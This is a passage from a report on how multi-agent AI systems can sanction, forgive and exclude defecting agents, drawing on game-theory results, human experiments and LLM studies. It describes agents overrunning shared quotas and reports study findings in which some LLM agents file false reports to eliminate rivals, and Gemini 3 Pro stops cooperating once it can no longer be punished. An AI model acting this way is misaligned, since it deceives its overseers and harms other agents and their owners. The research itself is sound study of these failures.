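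Finally, every step needs *a way back*. The Japanese offender could pay the fine and leave with his horse and tools. E's limit ends automatically after ten minutes, and its suspension ends when the owner has fixed the fault or changed the instructions. Without a way to end the suspension, E's owner would have little reason to fix anything.

### When the offender won't remember

Starting with small sanctions assumes that someone learns from them. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) considers what happens when the offender cannot. It proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. Sanctions rise from a warning to a rate limit, then to a suspension of privileges and eventually to a ban. Serious violations, such as abuse of the system, count for more than poor content.

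Johnson distinguishes two functions of a sanction because some agents are *stateless*, meaning they keep no memory between sessions. A sanction works as *deterrence* on agents that remember and on operators who pay attention, because they can see what further violations will lead to. For a stateless agent with an inattentive operator, it works only as *containment*, where the system blocks some of the harm even if nobody learns from the sanction.

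The temporary limit on E can contain harm even if E forgets everything and the ladder starts afresh after each limit. Suppose E overruns for three minutes and takes 60 calls from the others. The limit then frees 10 calls a minute for ten minutes, or 100 in all. Over the 13 minutes, A to D have 40 more calls between them than if E had complied, though some of their tasks may still run late during the first three minutes. With only a query and a warning, they would have lost 60 calls every three minutes.

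A penalty deters only if it outweighs the gain and E or its owner knows about it beforehand. Containment depends more on whether the operator can enforce the limit and keeps it in place until the cause is gone. A stateless agent that comes back unchanged after ten minutes will do the same thing again, so the operator should also send the warning to E's owner, and could add it to the instructions E reads at the start of each session. Johnson's protocol similarly lets agents and their operators look up the rules and their own standing, and notifies the operator at the higher steps.

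The protocol also treats broken agents separately. Random, scattered errors suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias suggests bad intent. A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Quarantine would suit a faulty retry loop, which could otherwise take E from a query to a suspension within minutes. But the protocol might misclassify the fault as bad intent, because a retry loop makes the same error every time.

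Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so the case for this ladder rests on argument. The argument for containment is fairly strong, since an agent can't exceed a cap that the service enforces. It is much less certain that a warning changes what an agent or its owner does next.

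## When should a defector be forgiven?

Suppose E's temporary limit has ended and E is back to 20 calls a minute. The operator has nothing more to do, but A must still decide whether to share search results with E again. The two used to swap results to save each other work, but A stopped when E began to overrun. If A never resumes, both lose that benefit, and E has less to gain from behaving well. If A resumes too readily, E may learn that it loses almost nothing by breaching the norm.

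The swap is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents, in which sharing useful results is cooperation and withholding them is defection. The payoffs are the same as before. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Unlike retaliation over the quota, A's refusal to share doesn't harm B, C or D.

### How one error starts a feud

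*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although it was the simplest strategy entered. It forgives quickly, since one cooperative move from the other player ends its retaliation.

Two tit-for-tat players can still get stuck retaliating against each other. Suppose a fault stops E from sending its results in round 2. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and A's move is listed first.

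| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (E's error) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Under tit-for-tat, A punishes the error by defecting in round 3. E sees only that A has defected, so it punishes A in round 4, and the two keep alternating. Each agent now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, even though both follow a rule of never defecting first.

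A second error can end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, show that two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make errors spend equal time in all four outcomes in the long run, so each gets an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Rarer errors make each spell of peace or feuding last longer but don't change this average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, also found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse at any level of noise, however low.

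Language-model agents can fall into the same pattern. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), agents instructed to have an agreeable personality played something close to tit-for-tat. When message delays were short, they quickly retaliated against a defection, which made chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation more likely.

### Three ways to end it

*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after cooperation, and also after a random share of defections. If both agents forgive a third of the time, each retaliation has a one in three chance of being the last, and an error leads to two further defections on average. Forgiveness has to be random because an agent cannot tell which defections were errors.

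*Contrite tit-for-tat* keeps track of who is in the wrong. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. It defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. E's error puts it in the wrong, so it does not answer A's retaliation in round 3. The retaliation also compensates A, which got 0 in round 2 and gets 5 in round 3. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated 100 populations that began with only constant defectors, in a version of the game with a slightly higher temptation to defect. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants came to dominate 79 of them.

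Contrition works only if both players agree on what happened. If E shared its results but A wrongly believes it didn't, A retaliates, believing this is justified. E sees an unprovoked attack, and the feud starts anyway. A log that both agents can read would prevent this, even if an entry were wrong. If the log wrongly shows that E defected and E accepts the entry, A retaliates once and both return to cooperation.

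Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. When E defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while A gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. The strategy also recovers from an error in A's log. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports that the strategy beat tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations.

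It would be a poor choice for A, though. Against a constant defector it cooperates every other round, so the defector averages (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, the same as they would get by cooperating. And if A once defected by mistake on a partner that never retaliates, A would get 5 and keep defecting.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared all three remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even better among players that had adapted. This suggests that agents should use contrition in a group whose owners can agree on a rule and a shared log, and generosity towards strangers.

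### How much generosity is safe?

If A forgives too often, E can profit from defecting. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of these two numbers:

1 − (T − R) / (R − S)

(R − P) / (T − P)

T is the temptation (5), R the reward (3), P the punishment (1) and S the sucker's payoff (0). The first expression is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so A can forgive up to a third of defections.

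Each expression rules out a different exploiter. The first deals with an E that defects once and then cooperates again. E gains T − R = 2 in the first round and loses R − S = 3 in the next unless A forgives. At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, the expected loss is 2/3 × 3 = 2, so E just breaks even. The second expression deals with an E that never cooperates. It gets 5 when A forgives and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff reaches 3 when A forgives half the time.

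| A's forgiveness rate | E defects every other round | E always defects | Further defections after an error, if both forgive at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Endless |
| 10% | 2.65 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 3 | 1 |

The middle columns show E's average payoff, which would be 3 under steady cooperation. At a forgiveness rate of 1/2, an E that defects every other round earns 3.25 and leaves A with 2. An agent's owner could find this weakness by trial and error, or by reading A's instructions if they are public.

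Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, trace the formula to Molander and describe a well-known computer experiment that arrived at the same number. It began with 99 random strategies and one that was almost tit-for-tat. At first, strategies close to constant defection spread. Then the near-tit-for-tat strategy took over and removed most of the defectors. Only after that did a generous strategy, which forgave about a third of defections, do well and drive out all the others.

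The formula assumes that two players meet endlessly, that each responds only to the other's last move, and that the payoffs are known and constant. If the swap might end soon, E has less to fear from retaliation. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, the limit falls from 33% to about 26%, and with a one in three chance it falls to zero. The gain from defecting matters even more, and A should be most forgiving when that gain is small. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 5, A could safely forgive 80% of defections, but if it were 6, A could not safely forgive any.

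### What people do when errors are common

People who know that errors happen are often patient with defectors. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. Each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another. In most sessions the computer reversed each move with a probability of 1 in 8, and players saw the move their partner made but not the one their partner intended.

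The researchers distinguished *leniency*, which meant continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, from *forgiveness*, which meant returning to cooperation after having punished. This report uses "forgiveness" more broadly. The table shows the sessions in which cooperation gave the partner 8 points.

| Chance of an error | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Return after punishing |
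|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players said they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. When errors occurred 1 time in 8, about 60% of players used lenient strategies whenever cooperation gave the partner at least 4 points, and many waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating. Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift.

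Patient strategies also did well when Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what each strategy would earn against the mix that people had used. When cooperation gave the partner 8 points and the error rate was 1 in 8, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points per game. Tit-for-tat would earn almost as much, at 29.0, but a player who never forgave a single defection would earn only 24.0, and a constant defector 21.0. When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, however, constant defection earned the most. A replication by Camerer et al. in 2016 succeeded, according to FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

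If punishment waits for two defections in a row, E can defect every other round without triggering it and, with payoffs of 5 and 3, average 4. In the experiment, a player who defected in the first round and was lenient afterwards would have earned slightly more than anyone else, but people did not discover this. Software that can try thousands of strategies probably would. Counting all defections in a period, as the ladder for the quota does, catches an agent that defects every other round.

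### How forgiving are language models?

In experiments, some language models tolerate frequent defection, while others tolerate almost none. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana et al. (2025) in which two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. The models kept cooperating until the opponent defected more than 30% of the time. An opponent that stayed just under that threshold would average about 3.6 points per round, and the model would average 2.1.

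In *CoopEval* (2026), which included newer models such as GPT-5.2, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had defected in the previous round. They therefore forgave at most 20% of the time, which is safe from exploitation under the formula, but two such players would retaliate at least four more times, on average, after a single error. The models also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

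Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and would keep cooperating after a betrayal, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when it could no longer be punished. Forgiving such a partner late in a game of known length is therefore risky.

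Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore make it much less forgiving even if its instructions stay the same, so owners have good reason to write the forgiveness rule down and test it after each upgrade.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80, and reports that longer recall weakened their intention to cooperate. Old defections should therefore probably count for less than recent ones, or expire after enough rounds without a new one.

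### What an apology adds

So far A has judged E only by its moves. E could also apologise, give back what it took, or accept a further loss to show that it means to comply. Each of these helps A in a different way.

If E apologises and names the breach, A learns that E knows the norm and agrees about what happened. Contrite tit-for-tat depends on that agreement. The apology is much weaker evidence of whether E will defect again. In the earlier example, 50 of the 95 agents that appeared to overrun were defectors. If all 95 apologise, the probability that E is a defector is still 53%.

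*Restitution* repairs the loss whatever E's motives are. If E returns 20 calls for every 20 it took, A to D have their calls again, though not the time they lost. Repayment can also be evidence of whether an agent is a defector. Suppose every compliant agent repays the calls, but only a quarter of defectors do. Then 45 compliant agents and about 12.5 defectors repay, and the probability that an agent that repaid is a defector falls to 22%. But if E has to repay only when caught, returning just what it took still leaves defection profitable on average.

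A *costly signal of regret* works because an agent that will comply expects to lose less by sending it than one that won't. E's owner might deposit 100 calls with the operator and lose them if E reaches the third step of the ladder again. An owner who has fixed the fault expects to get nearly all such deposits back, unlike one who plans to let E keep defecting. The deposit has to belong to the owner, because an agent that doesn't care about its budget can promise any amount of it.

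A language model can easily produce a fluent apology, whatever its instructions say about the next round. It may also have no memory of that apology in its next session. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that a model's statements about responsibility can poorly predict its conduct. The study paired 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game in which partners chose between safer and riskier locations and then divided the credit or blame. Among people, those who gave more weight to their partner's outcome were also less biased in their own favour when dividing responsibility. Among the agents, this link practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The agents also showed no detectable tendency to reciprocate a partner's last move. The study tested only one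 model, in a game without apologies, so it supports little more than caution about trusting an agent's apology.

A defector can win back cooperation by apologizing through its conduct. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and raising one agent's quantity lowered the other's profit. The researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, and the language-model agent retaliated with 5. When the opponent then dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. The researchers called the drop an apology, but it was closer to restitution, since the opponent took less than the agent did. This was a single scripted demonstration. The Claude agents that made truces over the shared program similarly backed their apologies by removing harmful code.

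### When the group speaks up

A defection damages more than A's attitude to E. If B, C and D saw E overrun and said nothing, A may also lose trust in them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) used fifteen OpenAI models to test what repairs this wider damage.

Eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names, shared out points for ten rounds. In one condition, two named members of an agent's own group then targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. After that, the two apologised, the two returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. After fifteen more rounds, Chen asked the agents how attached they felt to each group and had them divide ten points, which they could also keep.

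The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra. Attachment runs from −6 to +6, and a positive number means the agent said it felt closer to its own group than to the other. Favouritism is how many more points the agent gave to a member of its own group than to a member of the other.

| Response to the betrayal | Attachment right after the betrayal | Attachment 15 rounds later | Favouritism 15 rounds later |
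|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −1.3 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | −1.3 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | −1.2 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, while apology and repayment were about equally effective. The reprimand also repaired the damage in three Claude models. Chen explains this by conformity. In other tests, agents favoured whichever group they had seen members of their own group favour. A reprimand corrects the impression, left by the rest of the group's silence, that the betrayal was normal. The operator's public warning to E could therefore help keep A, B, C and D cooperating with one another even if E ignores it.

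None of this helped the offenders much. When the victim divided 10 points between an offender and an uninvolved member of the other group, the victim gave the offender about 0 on 14 of the 15 models. On the stronger models, the offender still received about 0 fifteen rounds later, after an apology, repayment or reprimand.

The test made forgiveness unattractive, which may explain what looks like a permanent grudge. Every point given to the offender was one less for the victim or for someone innocent, and the victim could expect nothing in return. The offenders had also attacked the victim for five rounds in a row, which was clearly deliberate. By contrast, A and E would both gain from resuming their swap of search results.

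In another of Chen's tests, a group member cheated to win a prize. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the cheater 5.6 points out of 10 if the cheater shared the prize with the group, and nothing otherwise. Agents can evidently respond to what an offender does afterwards. If A's instructions don't say what E must do to get the swap back, E may have no reason to repay anything.

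## When should a defector be shut out, and on whose word?

Suppose E starts overrunning again each time its limit ends, and its owner doesn't answer messages. A can permanently stop swapping search results with E without anyone's permission. Removing E from the search service is a bigger step that only the operator can take. It would free E's 20 calls a minute and give each of the other four agents 25 instead of 20. They would gain this even if E were innocent, so it matters a good deal whose word the operator takes.

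### Expulsion by vote

Economists have tested what happens when a group can vote its members out. In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds, and each dollar contributed paid 0.20 to every member. After every round but the last, the students saw what each member had given and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the members voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group with half the income, and each student who had voted for the expulsion paid a fee of 0.25.

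Without the vote, contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with the vote, contributions began at 83% and rose to almost 98% by round 12. Groups that had the vote from the start gave 87% in their first round and 90% to 94% after that, so practice doesn't explain the difference. Contributions collapsed in the final round, when nobody could be voted out, so the students had apparently cooperated mainly because they feared being voted out.

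Average earnings, including those of the people expelled, were higher in each of the twelve games with the expulsion vote than in any of the four without it. By contrast, the punishments in earlier experiments often left groups no richer.

The groups also chose their targets well. All 32 people they expelled were the lowest or second-lowest contributors at the time. About 18% of the votes went against people who had given more than average, but none of those people were expelled. In similar experiments where individuals could punish on their own, between a fifth and a third of the punishment was aimed at the highest contributors. People who want revenge on a generous member are usually a minority, so requiring half the votes stops them. People who received too few votes to be expelled tended to give more in the next round, so those votes still worked as warnings.

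Expelling someone still had a price. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that the average expelled member would have contributed another 14 dollars or so, worth 2.83 to each person who stayed. But after an expulsion, the others raised their contributions by about 0.86 each. If 15 members remain and the increase lasts, each of them earns this much more per round:

15 × 0.2 × 0.86 − 0.86 = 1.72

They therefore recover the loss, including the fee, within two rounds.

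### When the group needs the member

Losing a member hurts a small group more than a large one. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) had 96 students in Bonn play in groups of six, where each token contributed paid 0.6 to every member. Three votes were enough to exclude someone from a full group. Excluded students kept their 10 tokens a round but took no further part. If everyone contributes fully, each member earns 36 tokens a round in a group of six, 30 in a group of five and 24 in a group of four.

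The students excluded people anyway, with the 16 groups removing nine members in the first round and 33 by the end, about a third of all participants. Those who remained contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds. The average was still around 70% when excluded members were counted as contributing nothing, while contributions without exclusion declined sharply. Counting the excluded members also made the overall gain statistically weaker.

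Excluding a member who contributes nothing does not reduce the others' earnings. Five full contributors earn 0.6 × 50 = 30 tokens each, with or without a sixth member who gives nothing. But if the sixth member gives 4 tokens, each of the others loses 2.4 tokens a round by excluding them.

The same calculation applies to A's swap with E. If E often fails to share but is the only agent with access to a patent database, A may be better off with an unreliable partner than with none. E's owner may conclude that E can defect safely. A's owner could weaken E's position by finding a second source of patent data before threatening to end the swap.

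In both experiments, members of the public goods game had a reason to be careful about expelling a contributor, because losing one would make them poorer. Under the quota, expelling an agent from the search service gives the others more calls, whatever that agent did. The students' accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that A to D would vote as fairly.

### Walking away from a partner

Individuals can also discipline a defector by choosing other partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested this online with nearly 800 people in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in detail in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. The players started in networks of about 20, with a fifth of all possible links in place. In each round, a player could spend 50 points per neighbour to give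 each one 100, or give nothing to anyone. Since players had to treat all their neighbours alike, they could not withhold help from a defector without also withholding it from the cooperators they were linked to.

In some networks the links never changed. In others, the researchers picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and let one member of each pair make or break a link. Cooperation declined in the fixed networks and in those where 10% of pairs could change, but remained high where 30% could. Players tended to drop defectors and link with cooperators.

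Speed seems to have made the difference. At 30%, a cooperator had a 15% chance after each round to drop a particular defector, because the choice could go to either member of the pair. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, the cooperator had a 56% chance of getting at least one such opportunity. At 10%, that chance was only 23%, so a defector could expect to keep most of its partners until the game ended. An AI agent can usually refuse a partner at once, which should make walking away more effective.

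Exclusion may reform defectors as well as isolate them. Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) reports that uncooperative players were twice as likely to start cooperating after others shunned them. However, the shunning was not randomly assigned, so some of those players might have changed anyway.

If A wrongly refuses to swap with E, E loses little, because it can still swap with B, C and D. So A can reasonably refuse on its own evidence. A mistake can do more harm when all four rely on the same reputation record, because a single bad entry can then stop E from swapping with any of them.

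### Why a just refusal should not count as a defection

A newcomer to the service has no experience of E and must rely on E's reputation. One simple system for tracking reputation is *image scoring*, which the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. An agent's score rises when it helps someone and falls when it refuses, and others prefer to help agents with high scores.

Image scoring also penalises agents that refuse for good reason. If A stops sharing with E because E has defected, A's score falls. B may then refuse A because of its low score, and C may refuse B for the same reason. A would protect its score better by continuing to help E, which would leave E with no reason to change.

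The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986. Under a *standing* rule, agents lose their good standing if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but they can refuse a defector without losing it.

| What A does | Effect on A's image score | A's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with an agent in good standing | Rises | Good |
| Shares with a defector | Rises | Good |
| Refuses an agent in good standing | Falls | Bad |
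| Refuses a defector | Falls | Good |

Contrite tit-for-tat uses the same idea between two players. In a larger group, the idea requires more information than image scoring does. To judge A's refusal to help E, B has to know whether E was in bad standing at the time, which may depend on how E treated somebody else.

Standing can fail when agents keep private records. Suppose A, B, C and D each keep their own record of E's standing, and each record has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. All four will be right only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases they disagree, so one agent's justified refusal looks like a defection to another. B might then refuse A, and the refusals could spread to agents that never dealt with E. As with contrite tit-for-tat, a shared record would prevent this, even if an entry were wrong.

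### A new name for an old defector

A reputation is of little use if a defector can discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told invented stories in an online support group for people with eating disorders. After the members drove her out, she turned up in other groups with new stories.

Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up any name's history. Their rules also use a form of standing, because a player who defects when the rules require it remains in good standing.

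If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new names are free, a player can defect, collect the payoff of 2, and come back under a new name with a clean record. The players could prevent this by making newcomers *pay their dues*, which means that newcomers have to cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. Starting again is then worse than keeping a good name.

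Suppose a tenth of the players leave in each round and the same number arrive. Established players then have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of rounds to make changing names unprofitable. Averaged over all players, the payoff per round is:

1 − 0.1 / (2 − 0.1) = 0.95

When players can change names freely, they lose about 5% of what cooperation could earn them. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Some suspicion of newcomers is therefore unavoidable if anyone can change names, whatever the other rules are.

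The search service could deter blocked agents from returning under new accounts by giving every new account a lower quota at first. If an agent makes 40 calls a minute instead of the usual 20, and the operator takes three minutes to detect and block it, the agent gains 60 calls each time. Capping new accounts at 10 calls a minute for their first ten minutes would take away 100 calls, so an agent that opened a new account after each block would lose more calls than it gained. Every honest newcomer would also lose 100 calls.

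An entry fee would let the others trust newcomers from the start, but a fee high enough to deter a rich owner may keep out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies the identifier without seeing it, so the applicant stays anonymous. This uses a cryptographic technique called a *blind signature*, which Friedman and Resnick compare to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature comes through onto the letter.

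For AI agents, the identifier would have to be tied to the owner, like the record of offences. The intermediary would also have to decide whether two subsidiaries of the same company count as one owner or two, because a company that can register new subsidiaries cheaply has much the same advantage as a person who can get new pseudonyms for free.

### Copies as defectors and as voters

Exclusion can fail even when the owner doesn't disguise a replacement agent. If the operator removes E and its owner starts another agent with the same model and instructions, the new agent will probably overrun the quota too. The operator could ban every agent that runs on E's model, but this would punish owners whose agents have complied, perhaps including the owners of A to D. If E's instructions are the problem, suspending the owner's account makes more sense.

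Copies also make a vote less reliable. Suppose each of the other four agents has a 5% chance of mistaking an innocent E for a defector, and two votes are enough to remove it. If their errors are independent, they will wrongly remove E 1.4% of the time. If all four run on the same model and always make the same mistakes together, they will wrongly remove it 5% of the time.

An owner can also start extra agents to win a vote. Giving each owner one vote would stop this, but the agents' errors would still not be independent if they all run on the same model. Checking a different kind of evidence, such as the service's own count, would probably help more than adding another voter.

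### When defectors file the complaints

The students in the voting experiments saw an accurate list of everyone's contributions. Agents in a large system often have to rely on other agents' reports, some of which will be false. Ye and Steinhardt studied this problem in three simulated settings where agents competed and could report one another for breaking the norms.

| Setting | What each agent does | What it earns | Source of the norms |
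|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts advertisements for a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a rival | A point if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | The fish it catches | A United Nations code for fisheries |

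The simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Most simulations used a version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by giving copies of the model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, none of it related to advertising, chatbots or fish. The good agents in those simulations had extra training on good advice and secure code. In other simulations, the researchers used prompts to make agents bad. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, another hinted at misusing the reports, and the harshest was an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

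Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target immediately. The specially trained bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed far more false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to. Some bad agents, but no good ones, reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. In both settings, the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

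In the fishery, the same bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains the difference. An agent selling a product gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of whoever is emptying the lake. However, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

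The rate of false reporting barely changed between 16 and 64 agents, so it did not depend on having many rivals. The main results also held with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

E could misuse reports in the same way. It might accuse A of overrunning the quota, either to distract the operator or to get a share of A's calls. Removing any agent from the search service frees 20 calls, so the agents' incentives are closer to the rival advertisers' than to the fishers'.

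### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for deciding when a report should remove an agent:

- *Naive* removes every agent that anyone reports.
- *Checked* has a small language model compare the target's last three rounds with the norms, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire* adds a penalty to this check. If the model rejects a report, the rule removes the reporter.
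- *RepVote* gives each reporter a reliability score, which determines how much its reports count.
- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's score more steeply.

Backfire discourages false reports, but it treats an honest mistake like a malicious accusation. If A misreads the log once and reports E in good faith, A is shut out. The two reliability rules respond to a false report only by giving the reporter's later reports less weight.

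In RepVote, a reporter with v valid and f false reports has a reliability of:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3, or 0.67. When it reports someone, the rule adds its reliability to the target's suspicion score. A check takes place once that score reaches 0.67, so a new reporter can trigger one alone. After the check, the target's score returns to zero, and the reliability of everyone who reported the target goes up or down.

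EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The first false report adds 3 to the denominator of the reporter's reliability score, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A reporter with no valid reports therefore drops from 2/3 to 2/6 (0.33) after one false report and to 2/12 (0.17) after two.

| False reports so far | Reliability, RepVote | Reports needed for a check | Reliability, EscRepVote | Reports needed for a check |
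|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

The growing penalty is meant to stop an agent from building trust with true reports and then using that trust to file false ones. Under RepVote, two valid reports make up for each false one. Under EscRepVote, a reporter needs 6 valid reports to get back to 0.67 after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote without ever dropping below its starting reliability, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

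An honest agent that reports often will also make mistakes, and the formula treats them in the same way. If 5% of A's reports are wrong, A will have about 15 false reports after 300, and its reliability will have fallen to about 0.44:

(2 + 285) / (3 + 285 + 3 × 120) = 287 / 648

By then, A's reports would no longer trigger a check on their own, even though 95% of them were right. A service that runs for months should probably let old mistakes expire, just as it should let old defections expire.

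### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested every rule in all 12 combinations of the three settings and four types of bad agent. They scored each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Random removals would score 1, and higher is better.

| Rule | Social media, trained bad agents | Chatbots, trained bad agents | Fishing, trained bad agents | Lowest of all 12 | Highest of all 12 |
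|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Its worst result was well above random, though its best was not the highest overall. In 8 of the 12, it also used less computation for checks than Checked, because reports from unreliable agents often didn't lead to a check.

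Backfire was the best rule in five combinations, all with bad agents whose prompts hinted at misusing reports or told them to. Those agents filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But with the specially trained chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest result of any rule, because it removed good agents for their own mistakes and for the checker's. So Backfire would be a good choice only for an operator who already knows that most false reports are deliberate.

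Small differences between the scores may be due to chance, since each score is an average of only eight runs. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with four runs per setting, its score for social media with trained bad agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. They also tried other penalty factors in that test. A factor of 3 did best in six of nine settings and a factor of 1 never did, but the results for larger factors showed no clear pattern. The results therefore support penalising false reports more heavily than true ones are rewarded, but give weaker support for a factor of 3 specifically.

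The simulations also differ from a real service in ways that would matter. Half of the agents were bad, which is far more than most operators would expect, and removed agents could not come back under a new name. The mathematical analysis of reliability considers one reporter at a time. It doesn't cover agents that agree to accuse the same target, or an agent that files false reports only when the gain is large. No one attacked the checker either, although a defector could try to write posts that mislead it.

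### What the operator should check before removing E

The quota is easier to enforce than a norm against misleading advertisements, because the service's own count shows whether E made 40 calls, even if A is unreliable. Reliability scores become useful when checking a report takes real effort or judgement, for example if A accuses E of sharing false search results.

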